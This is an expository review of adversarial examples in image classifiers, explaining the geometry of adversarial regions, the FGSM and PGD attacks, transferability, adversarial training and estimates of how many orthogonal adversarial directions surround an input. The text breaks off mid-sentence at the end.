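# Adversarial subspaces: the regions around ordinary inputs where classifiers fail

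## What does a classifier do away from its training data?

An adversarial subspace is a family of directions along which a very small change to an input makes a trained classifier give a wrong answer. Strictly, it is the set of all points that can be reached from one input by combining several such directions at right angles to one another. Many papers use the term more loosely for a connected patch of misclassified inputs close to a correctly classified one, though "adversarial region" is a clearer name for that. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Such a network can classify nearly every ordinary test picture correctly and still be wrong throughout large regions a tiny distance from those pictures.

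### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and bird, has images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image has 3,072 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, called the input space. Images from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, usually enter a classifier at 224 by 224 pixels, so their input space has 150,528 dimensions. Changing an image moves it to another point in the input space, and each move has a direction and a length.

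From the pixel values a classifier computes one number per class. These numbers are the class scores, or logits, and the classifier picks the class with the highest. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 5, 3 and 0, for example, become about 88%, 12% and a little under 1%. The classifier's confidence is the probability of the class it picked, here 88%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so 105, 103 and 100 would give the same result. They always add up to one, so the classifier can't answer "none of these". Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, points out that a network trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently label a handwritten digit a cat. High confidence means that one logit is well above the rest, but the label may still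 be wrong.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal, so neither of the two leading classes can have a probability above one half there. The boundary divides the entire input space into cells, each with one label, so even an image of random static gets a label.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns pixels into scores, to lower a loss. The usual loss for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This loss is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and training pushes the network's outputs towards the right answers on those images and on any mirrored or shifted copies the engineers add. Training uses no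 other images, so the network's answer for a new image is whatever the fitted formula yields, and in that sense is an extrapolation.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a stricter definition. A new image counts as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training set, meaning that some weighted average of training images reproduces it exactly. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of the earlier points unless there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ of them. For $d$ = 3,072 that is roughly $10^{459}$ points. Photographs are not distributed like uniform draws from a ball, but experiments with real images gave similar results. When Balestriero and colleagues described CIFAR images by 10 features taken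 at random from a trained network, 92% of test images lay inside the training hull. With 20 features 21% did, and with 30 none did. Yousefzadeh checked CIFAR-10 in full pixel space and found every test image outside the training hull, the farthest by about a quarter of the hull's width.

Ordinary networks classify about 95% of those test images correctly, so they evidently extrapolate well in many cases, and lying outside the hull cannot by itself explain an error. Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that whether a point lies inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will do. The training data do not determine the outputs at other points, so good behaviour there has to come from the architecture and the training procedure, and either may work better in some directions than in others.

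A common explanation for why extrapolation succeeds so often is that natural images occupy a small part of the input space. On this view, they lie on or near a data manifold, a curved set with comparatively few dimensions, and moving along it corresponds to changes such as turning the object or dimming the light. Directions that lead away from the manifold are called off-manifold directions, and the training images vary little or not at all along them. The manifold is an assumption, since nobody has an exact description of the set of natural images. Even if the data do lie on a manifold, new points can still require extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues placed artificial data on a one-dimensional curve that wound through many dimensions, and new points on the curve still fell outside the convex hull of the old ones.

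### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, a weakness that Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in deep networks in 2013. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to such changes, state the condition formally. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a change $\delta$ succeeds if

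$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f(\cdot)_c$ is the score for class $c$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and it means nothing until one says how to measure size. Two measures, or norms, dominate the literature. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

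The usual L-infinity budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Pixel values are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software commonly rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. The CIFAR-10 budget therefore lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. The permitted images fill a box around the original. Under an L2 budget they fill a ball, usually of radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10. An attacker could use all of that to move one value by half its range, or spread it evenly and move every value by little more than two steps.

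Researchers choose these figures so that the correct label should stay the same anywhere within the budget. For the smallest budgets, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than 1/255 of the range, because an 8-bit image discards anything finer. At 8/255, researchers rely on human judgement that the label hasn't changed. Croce and colleagues also concede that resisting small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since a real attacker could rotate or recolour a picture.

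The box is small compared with the spacing of the data. On the 0-to-255 scale, its farthest corner is about 443 units from the original image in straight-line distance. Yousefzadeh measured an average of 4,838 units between two CIFAR-10 training images, and 701 between the closest pair. By these figures, the box around a training image contains no other training image, so the network's behavior inside it is based on a single example. Yousefzadeh warns that pixel distance is an imperfect guide to meaning, because changing the background behind a cat moves the image a long way without changing what it shows. This is more of a problem when comparing distant images than when considering changes too faint to see.

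The decision boundary also has a different shape at this range. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that the boundary is, on average, more sharply curved between test images and adversarial points than between pairs of test images.

### Two attacks

Attackers find adversarial examples using the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. The calculus is the same as in training, except that an attack changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. Random noise is much less effective because the effects of changing different pixel values mostly cancel, so the scores barely change.

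Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method. With $\theta$ standing for the network's weights, it computes

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss, and the attack changes all the values at once by the full budget. It needs only one gradient computation. Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the attack is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible change.

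The weakness of a single step is that the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only near $x$, and the loss may bend before the step is complete. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\Pi$ moves any point outside the budget to the nearest permitted one, so the attack increases the loss while staying inside the box. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, typically started it from a random point in the box, and on CIFAR-10 they used steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. To see whether the starting point mattered, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this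 as evidence that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Projected gradient descent with random restarts became the standard reference attack.

An attack's success depends heavily on its budget. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a network classified 98.63% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set correctly. Under projected gradient descent with 20 steps, its accuracy fell to 93.90% at a budget of 0.05, 75.14% at 0.10, 32.47% at 0.15 and 0.41% at 0.30. All four budgets are larger than 8/255 (about 0.03), most of them several times larger. Digits allow unusually large budgets because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, and a person can read them through heavy distortion.

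Photograph classifiers fail under much smaller perturbations. RobustBench tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that includes two variants of projected gradient descent, and reports robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still gets right after all four. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 94.78% to 0.0% under perturbations of up to 8/255, and that of an ordinary ImageNet network fell from 76.52% to 0.0% at 4/255. Ordinary training has not fixed the problem since. A face-recognition network in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) had 95.8% test accuracy and zero robust accuracy at 0.031.

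A robust accuracy of zero is conclusive, because the attack has produced a wrong answer for every image. A high score is weaker evidence, because computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. An attack gives only an upper limit, which a better attack may lower. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences in 2020, robust accuracy was lower than the original figure for all but one, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight.

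### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient in either formula requires the model's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attacker with full knowledge of the model white-box and one with little or no knowledge black-box, though a black-box attacker may still be able to send inputs to the model and read its answers. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead calls an attacker with query access gray-box and keeps "black-box" for one who cannot query the model at all. Hiding the weights gives little protection against an attacker who can make enough queries. One component of AutoAttack uses only the network's outputs, and by itself it cut the face-recognition network's accuracy from 95.8% to 0.2%.

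An attacker without any access can instead train or download a different model, called the surrogate, and use its gradients to make an adversarial example. They then submit the example to the target model, the one they want to fool. If the target also gets it wrong, the example has transferred.

The best-known defence, adversarial training, builds the attack into the training procedure. At each step an attack alters the training images within the budget, and the network then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

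$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big],$$

that is, find the weights for which the worst permitted change does the least damage, averaged over the data. The method helps, but at a price and only in part. Four high-performing ImageNet classifiers of this kind, which Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, were right on 71.0% to 79.7% of unaltered images and on 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

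### Four questions

An attack returns one misclassified point per run, which could be an isolated flaw or the edge of a wide misclassified region. The first step is therefore to establish how large these regions are and in how many directions they extend. The classifier's confidence inside them also matters. If the leading scores were always close there, a user could discard the doubtful answers, but the softmax function doesn't guarantee that they will be close.

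The other two questions concern causes. One is why training produces classifiers that reliably label new photographs correctly, yet leaves these regions so close to those photographs. Zhang and colleagues list several rival explanations, including the near-linear behaviour of networks and gaps in the training data, and consider the question unsettled. The other is why an image made to fool one network can also fool a network the attacker has never seen, which has different weights and sometimes a different architecture.

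## Are adversarial examples isolated points or parts of larger regions?

Researchers at first leaned towards the view that adversarial examples are isolated points. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found an adversarial example very close to every image they tried, whether a handwritten digit or a photograph. An adversarial distortion of only about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small digit classifier's accuracy to zero. Random Gaussian noise more than fifteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly.

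Szegedy and colleagues inferred that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would almost never hit. They suggested that these pockets might be dense in the way the rational numbers are. There is a fraction between any two real numbers, but a real number picked at random has zero probability of being a fraction. Adversarial examples could likewise lie next to every test image and almost never turn up in a test set. The researchers offered this only as a possible explanation, and said they didn't know how often such inputs occur.

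*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a toy classifier that behaves this way. It sorts numbers into positive and negative, and is right about every irrational number and wrong about every fraction. It would score perfectly on randomly drawn numbers, even though each of them has errors arbitrarily close to it. According to the paper, the analogy is flawed because it doesn't explain how training would produce such a strange rule.

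The 2013 results contained another difficulty for the view that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. The attack also fooled a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, at an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. A linear classifier assigns each class a single convex region with flat sides, so one class cannot form isolated pockets inside another's region.

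### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2013 paper, took the linear case as the model for all the others. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the image and $w$ holds one weight per input value. An attacker who may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$ does best to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. The lead then falls by

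$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ the average absolute weight.

If the average weight is 0.01 and the budget is 4/255, or about 0.016, the lead falls by about 0.48 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and by about 23.6 on an ImageNet image, which has 150,528. The maximum change to any single value is the same in both cases. A lead of 2 gives the top class a probability of 88% over a single rival, so a loss of 23.6 would overturn almost any prediction. If the attacker chose each sign at random and the weights were of equal size, the lead on the ImageNet image would typically move by only 0.06, about 388 times less. The comparison between image sizes assumes that the average weight stays the same as inputs grow. If weights shrank in proportion to $1/n$, the loss would not grow.

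On this account, adversarial examples fill broad regions. To fool the classifier, a perturbation only has to point partly along the gradient of the loss and be long enough, and many perturbations meet both conditions.

Goodfellow and colleagues had two kinds of evidence that deep networks behave much like linear models. The first was the success of the fast gradient sign method, which relies entirely on a linear approximation. With a perturbation budget of 0.25, it raised the error of a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and it fooled a deep network on 89.4% of digits. The second came from moving an image of a 4 steadily further in the gradient-sign direction and recording the ten logits. The logits rose and fell in nearly straight segments, and once the label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of distances. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that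 adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, although the experiment covered only one direction from one image.

The strict version of the linear hypothesis, that a network is linear around each input, has since failed a direct test. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. The logits of such a network are exactly linear within each of a huge number of flat-sided cells, and the slope changes from one cell to the next. If the network were linear around an image, the image and its adversarial version would share a cell. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different cells, and that a line in the gradient-sign direction crosses more cells than a line in a random direction. The result is weaker evidence against broad adversarial regions, because counting cells doesn't show how sharply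 the slope changes between them. If the changes are frequent but small, moving an image in the gradient-sign direction would still bring it steadily closer to the wrong class.

### Noise probes and two-dimensional maps

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested the pocket hypothesis by adding noise to adversarial images. If an image sat in a tiny pocket, a little noise would move it out. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear digit classifier, a convolutional digit classifier, and OverFeat, a network for ImageNet photographs. For each image, they made 100 noisy copies at each noise level. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial change.

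Tabacof and Valle had to add noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had created the adversarial images to dislodge them completely from their wrong labels, especially for OverFeat. The original images were even more stable. Results varied a good deal between images, which the averages don't show. With OverFeat, for nearly every image, either all 100 noisy copies kept the label or all 100 lost it. Tabacof and Valle therefore claimed only that many adversarial images lie in fairly dense regions. Their ImageNet sample was also narrow, with 25 photographs from five classes, each pushed towards five wrong labels.

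David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow mapped how a classifier labels the inputs around an image, in work that became a chapter of *Perturbations, Optimization, and Statistics*. Each map, often called a church window plot after its patches of colour, shows a flat slice through the input space with the original image at the centre. The horizontal axis follows an adversarial direction, and the vertical axis follows a direction at right angles to it. Colours show the label the classifier gives each point on a grid. In a typical map, the wrong class fills one side and has a nearly straight edge, so moving up or down has little effect on the label. In his 2016 lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow compared these maps with maps along random directions to argue that adversarial examples are not noise.

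*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) cites this work as evidence that adversarial examples form a space of at least two dimensions. A flat map cannot show that the space has more than two. Widths on different maps may also not be comparable. *DeepAdversaries* (2021), which used similar plots for galaxy images, cautions that each plot has its own scale.

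### Connected classes and mostly flat boundaries

Noise and maps cover only the neighbourhood of an image. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether a whole class forms one region or many. They took pairs of images to which an ImageNet network gave the same label and searched for a path between them along which the label never changed. Their algorithm first tries the straight line. If the label changes somewhere on it, the algorithm takes the midpoint, if necessary makes the smallest change that restores its label, and repeats the procedure on each half.

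They ran the search on three kinds of image pairs, with 1,000 pairs of each kind. The first kind consisted of two ordinary photographs. The second paired a photograph with an adversarial image made from a different class, and the third paired a photograph with random static that they had altered until the network gave it the right label. The search found a path between every pair. The paths had about ten intermediate points and were on average only 0.01% longer than a straight line.

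The pairs with an adversarial image are the most direct test of the pocket hypothesis. An altered photograph of another object that the network labels "puma" is in the same region as the photographs of real pumas, so it isn't in an isolated pocket. The regions are not convex, however. A blend of two images from a region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually did not.

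The researchers checked points spaced at one ten-thousandth of the distance between the two images, and they acknowledge that the label could in principle change between those points. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) independently found a similar pattern among correctly classified test images of ships. Of the straight lines between these images, 89% never left the "ship" class, and chains of such lines linked every pair of images.

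Theorems guarantee connected class regions only under restrictive conditions. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) quotes one by Nguyen and colleagues for networks in which no layer is wider than the one before it. If the weight matrices have full rank, and the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value, then every class region is connected. Rectified linear units don't meet the activation condition, and many image networks have a first layer wider than the input. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a related result shows that a network needs a layer wider than the input to have disconnected regions. Practical networks could therefore have disconnected regions, and the evidence that they generally don't is experimental.

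Connectedness may also have little to do with what a network has learned. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, again found nearly straight paths between images with similar predictions. They conjecture that such paths exist even in untrained networks, because a high-dimensional space has so many directions that there is almost always a way around an obstacle. A connected region can also be very thin in places, so finding a path through it reveals little about its width.

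Fawzi and colleagues found the nearest point on the decision boundary to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured how much the boundary curves there in every direction. The curvature in a given direction is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary, so a flat boundary has zero curvature. For both networks they tested, the curvature was close to zero in the large majority of directions and substantial in only a few. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* reports a new way of measuring curvature that corrects errors in earlier approaches, so the exact values from older studies may be inaccurate.

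### Why random noise rarely finds these regions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) explain in *Robustness of classifiers* why random noise almost never lands in misclassified regions, even though these regions are large and close to ordinary inputs. They consider an attacker who can choose the best direction within a random subspace of dimension $m$, inside an input space of dimension $d$. Setting $m = 1$ gives ordinary random noise, and $m = d$ gives an unrestricted attack.

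Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance $r$ from the image. The shortest route runs straight at it, along a unit vector $u$. The restricted attacker can use only the part of $u$ that lies inside the subspace. The squared components of a unit vector add up to one, so $m$ of the $d$ components hold on average a share $m/d$ of the total, and the usable part has a length of about $\sqrt{m/d}$. Each unit of movement therefore brings the image only $\sqrt{m/d}$ units closer to the boundary, and the distance the attacker must cover is

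$$r_m \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r.$$

For ImageNet, $d$ = 150,528. The table uses $r$ = 0.5 as an example, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and also gives the typical change per value in units of 1/255.

| Dimensions open to the attacker ($m$) | Multiple of the minimum distance | Length of the change | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one random direction) | 388 | 194 | about 128 steps |
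| 1,505 (1% of all dimensions) | 10 | 5 | about 3 steps |
| 150,528 (no restriction) | 1 | 0.5 | a third of a step |

A random change has to ruin the picture before it reaches the boundary, whereas the best change is smaller than the rounding error of an ordinary image file. The middle row is more surprising because the attacker, limited to a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions, still needs only about three steps per value.

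For a single direction, 388 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary, and half of all random directions need more than about 575 times the minimum distance to reach it. The formula becomes much more accurate as $m$ grows. For a linear classifier, the theoretical bounds are within about 15% of it once $m$ reaches 250.

A similar law holds for curved boundaries if they bend gently enough. The proof measures bending by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, and at $m$ = 1,505 it requires balls with a radius more than 500 times $r$. This is hard to verify in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues instead tested the predicted distances on 1,000 images per network, with a new random subspace for each image. At 1% of the dimensions, the average distance was 1.04 times the predicted value for two ImageNet networks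 and 1.10 times for a small CIFAR-10 network. They also tried a non-random subspace built from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes. A combination of these words too faint to see changed a photograph's label.

Szegedy and colleagues were right that random sampling would almost never find an adversarial example, but the law explains this without the pocket hypothesis. If a classifier has a flat boundary near an ImageNet photograph, the points beyond it are all misclassified, and they aren't isolated, because they form one unbroken region. In a ball around the photograph with a radius ten times the distance to the boundary, this region extends far past the ball's edge but takes up less than one part in $10^{300}$ of its volume. This is because in so many dimensions nearly all of the volume lies close to the plane through the centre at right angles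 to $u$.

The same geometry limits what we can learn by adding noise to an adversarial image. An image only slightly past a flat boundary will keep its wrong label under strong noise, because the noise hardly moves it back towards the boundary. Tabacof and Valle's experiment is therefore evidence against small enclosed pockets, which noise would leave in almost any direction, but it does not show how deep the misclassified regions are.

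### Three meanings of "adversarial subspace"

In one paper, Tramèr and colleagues use "adversarial subspace" to mean both a contiguous region of misclassified inputs and the span of several orthogonal adversarial directions at one input.

A third sense is a span of directions shared by many inputs. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, an earlier version of the connectedness study, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) collected the directions in which the boundary curves most around 100 training images and kept the 200 that best summarised them. They then measured the proportion of a perturbation's length that lay within the span of these directions. It was 0.25 for random noise, about what one would expect for 200 dimensions out of 3,072, and 0.64 and 0.60 for adversarial perturbations in the two networks. For the difference between two ordinary images it was about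 0.10, so natural variation lies mostly outside the span. Noise within the span also caused more errors than noise outside it. Such a shared span is a property of the classifier, and it would help to explain universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many images.

Strictly speaking, a region of adversarial examples is not a subspace at all. A linear subspace contains the zero vector and, for every vector in it, the reverse of that vector and all its multiples. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at an image, and suppose that misclassification requires the loss to rise by $\gamma$. Under a linear approximation, the successful perturbations are those that satisfy

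$$g \cdot \delta \ge \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The zero perturbation fails the first condition, and so does any successful perturbation that is shrunk far enough. The reverse of a successful perturbation also fails, because if $\delta$ raises the loss by $\gamma$, then $-\delta$ lowers it by the same amount. Together, the two conditions describe a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off one side of a ball. The successful directions from the image form a cone around the gradient. For example, if the required rise is half of what the full budget could achieve, the cone includes every direction within 60 degrees of the gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) refers to a "cone" of adversarial examples near a data point.

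A cap has as many dimensions as the input space, since a point inside it can move slightly in any direction without leaving. When researchers report a smaller dimension, they have usually counted how many mutually orthogonal directions fit inside the cone, which measures how wide the cone is.

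## How many adversarial directions surround one input?

Tramèr and colleagues made the first estimates of how many mutually orthogonal adversarial directions a single input has. Their most productive technique, the Gradient Aligned Adversarial Subspace method, approximates the loss as linear, which turns the count into a geometry problem with an exact answer.

### Fitting perpendicular vectors around the gradient

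Under the linear approximation, a perturbation $\delta$ succeeds if $g \cdot \delta \ge \gamma$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $\gamma$ the rise in loss that causes a misclassification. For a perturbation that uses the full L2 budget $\varepsilon$, this means that the cosine of its angle with the gradient must be at least

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon \,\|g\|}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is also the share of the budget that an attacker moving straight along the gradient would need. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the maximum number of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that can all have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with $g$ is $1/\alpha^2$, rounded down, or the dimension of the input space if that is smaller.

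The upper limit comes from Bessel's inequality, an extension of Pythagoras's theorem. The squared components of $g$ along perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, \ldots, u_k$ cannot add up to more than the squared length of $g$. Each component is at least $\alpha\|g\|$, so

$$\|g\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} (g\cdot u_i)^2 \;\ge\; k\,\alpha^2\,\|g\|^2,$$

and dividing by $\|g\|^2$ gives $k \le 1/\alpha^2$.

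To reach this limit, the vectors must all make the same angle with the gradient. The diagonal of a square makes an angle of 45 degrees with the sides it meets at a corner, and for a cube the angle is about 55 degrees. In $k$ dimensions, the cosine of this angle is $1/\sqrt{k}$. Tramèr and colleagues in effect placed a corner of a $k$-dimensional cube at the image, rotated the cube until the diagonal from that corner lay along the gradient, and used the edges at that corner as attack directions.

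Suppose the budget $\varepsilon$ is 5, the gradient $g$ has length 1 and the loss has to rise by $\gamma = 1$. An attacker who moves straight along the gradient needs only a fifth of the budget, so $\alpha = 0.2$. This allows $1/\alpha^2 = 25$ mutually perpendicular directions, each about 78 degrees from the gradient. A budget of 10 would allow 100 directions, and a budget of 2.5 only six. In general the count is about $(\varepsilon\|g\|/\gamma)^2$, so it grows with the square of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues reverse this relationship in their verbal summary, where they describe the count as proportional to $\gamma$ and inversely proportional to $\varepsilon$.

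A real network's loss isn't linear, so they tested every vector on the network and counted only those that caused an error. They usually didn't know $\gamma$ in advance, so they tried several values and kept the one that produced the most misclassifications.

### Counts for digits, malware and photographs

In their main experiment, Tramèr and colleagues used two fully connected networks that classify MNIST digits, which have 28 by 28 pixels. They made adversarial images for a source network with two hidden layers and tested them on a target network with four. With an L2 budget of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly, they found an average of 44.28 successful directions per image on the source network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. Of the 44.28, an average of 24.87 also worked on the target. The averages were much lower for a pair of convolutional networks, with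 15.18 successful directions on the source, of which 2.24 also worked on the target.

By the formula, 44 directions correspond to a cosine of about 0.15, or an angle of 81 degrees, so the vectors are almost perpendicular to the gradient. But in 784 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 50,000 comes even that close to it. A network can therefore have dozens of orthogonal adversarial directions and still withstand random noise.

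The tilted directions transferred less well than the best single direction. When Tramèr and colleagues used the method to find just one direction, it transferred 94% of the time between the fully connected networks and 69% of the time between the convolutional ones. Directions in the full sets transferred about 56% and 15% of the time, respectively. A likely reason is that each vector in a full set raises the loss only enough to fool the source network. It moves the input just past the source's boundary, and the target's boundary, though usually close, may lie slightly farther out.

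Other search methods gave very different counts within the same budget. One searched only the cell around the original image where the network is exactly linear, and required each new solution to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. It found an average of 2.58 directions per image, and for 70% of the images none of the directions transferred. Another method used second derivatives as well as the gradient, on a network with smooth activations. It found one direction, almost identical to the gradient, and the best change perpendicular to that direction did not cause an error.

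Tramèr and colleagues also tested networks that detect Android malware from 1,000 yes-or-no features. They sorted the most influential features into separate groups of at most ten and flipped one group at a time. Changes to separate groups are orthogonal because they have no feature in common. On average, 42 groups per program caused a misclassification, and 22 of these transferred, whereas flipping ten random features caused no more errors than usual. The researchers didn't verify that the altered programs would still do what the originals did.

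*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* left the L-infinity version of the counting problem open, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which has the same lead author, gives a solution. Each attack raises or lowers every pixel value by the full budget, as the fast gradient sign method does. To get $k$ perpendicular patterns, the researchers used a table of plus and minus ones whose rows are mutually perpendicular and each add up to $\sqrt{k}$. For each attack, they repeated one row across all the pixel values and reversed the signs wherever the gradient was negative.

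For $k$ = 4, the rows are the four arrangements of three pluses and one minus, so each pattern agrees with the gradient on three quarters of the values. For $k$ = 100, each pattern agrees with the gradient on 55% of the values and opposes it on 45%, but still raises the loss, on average, by a tenth as much as the fast gradient sign method does. The researchers looked for up to 100 adversarial directions around each of 500 ImageNet photographs, using budgets of up to 16/256. On an ordinary network, they found more than 50 such directions around 30% of the photographs.

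### Are mixtures of these directions adversarial too?

If the vectors span an adversarial subspace, mixtures of them should also cause errors. Tramèr and colleagues sampled random points in the span, all at a distance of 5 from the image. The fully connected source network misclassified 99% of these points, and the target network misclassified 89%. For the convolutional networks, the figures were 80% and 63%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the vectors span a dense subspace of adversarial inputs.

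The strength of this evidence depends on how they drew the points, which they describe only as random. Let $c_i$ be the weight of the $i$-th vector in a mixture. Under the linear approximation each vector alone raises the loss by $\gamma$, and a mixture rescaled to the same length raises it by

$$\gamma \cdot \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}.$$

If no weight is negative, the fraction is at least one and every mixture succeeds. If the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the fraction exceeds one only about 16% of the time.

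A success rate of 99% therefore has two possible explanations. If the researchers used only positive weights, a linear loss would produce the same result, but the samples covered only a tiny part of the span, since 44 weights have about 18 trillion possible combinations of signs and only one is all positive. If they used weights of both signs, the loss must be far from linear at a distance of 5, because reversing a successful change would nearly always have produced another success. The result would support the claim that most of the span is adversarial at that distance only in the second case.

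### Does clipping invalidate the counts?

Dylan Paiton, David Schultheiss and colleagues raise a different objection in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They argue that the 2017 conclusions about dimension rest on ill-defined subspaces. Adding a perturbation can push a pixel below 0 or above 1, so Tramèr and colleagues clipped each altered image, resetting such pixels to the nearest permitted value. Clipping can change a perturbation's direction, and when Paiton and colleagues examined the clipped perturbations for 100 digits, they found no exactly perpendicular pair.

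Clipping affects digits particularly strongly. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1. After clipping, a pixel at 0 can only rise and a pixel at 1 can only fall, so any two perturbations that both change such a pixel must change it in the same direction. These pixels can only add to the dot product of the two perturbations, which tends to bring the angle between them below 90 degrees.

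However, $k$ vectors span $k$ dimensions whenever they are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, even if they aren't perpendicular. Two vectors 60 degrees apart span a plane just as two perpendicular ones do. Likewise, $k$ vectors span $k$ dimensions if every pair is separated by the same angle, greater than zero and no more than 90 degrees. The angles Paiton and colleagues report therefore do not show that clipping reduced the dimension of the span. The counted images are also real adversarial examples within the budget, because clipping can only shorten a perturbation.

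The objection is a bigger problem if the count is meant to measure width. Even a very narrow cone contains as many linearly independent vectors as the input space has dimensions, so finding many of them reveals little about how wide the cone is. Only a count of perpendicular directions measures that. The clipped vectors are not all perpendicular, so 44.28 may overstate how many perpendicular directions succeed.

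### Searching for the boundary one direction at a time

Paiton and colleagues built the pixel limits into their own search, so they had no need to clip. They first look for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image, then for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, then for the smallest one perpendicular to both, and so on. For an image $x$ with correct class $i$, step $m$ is to

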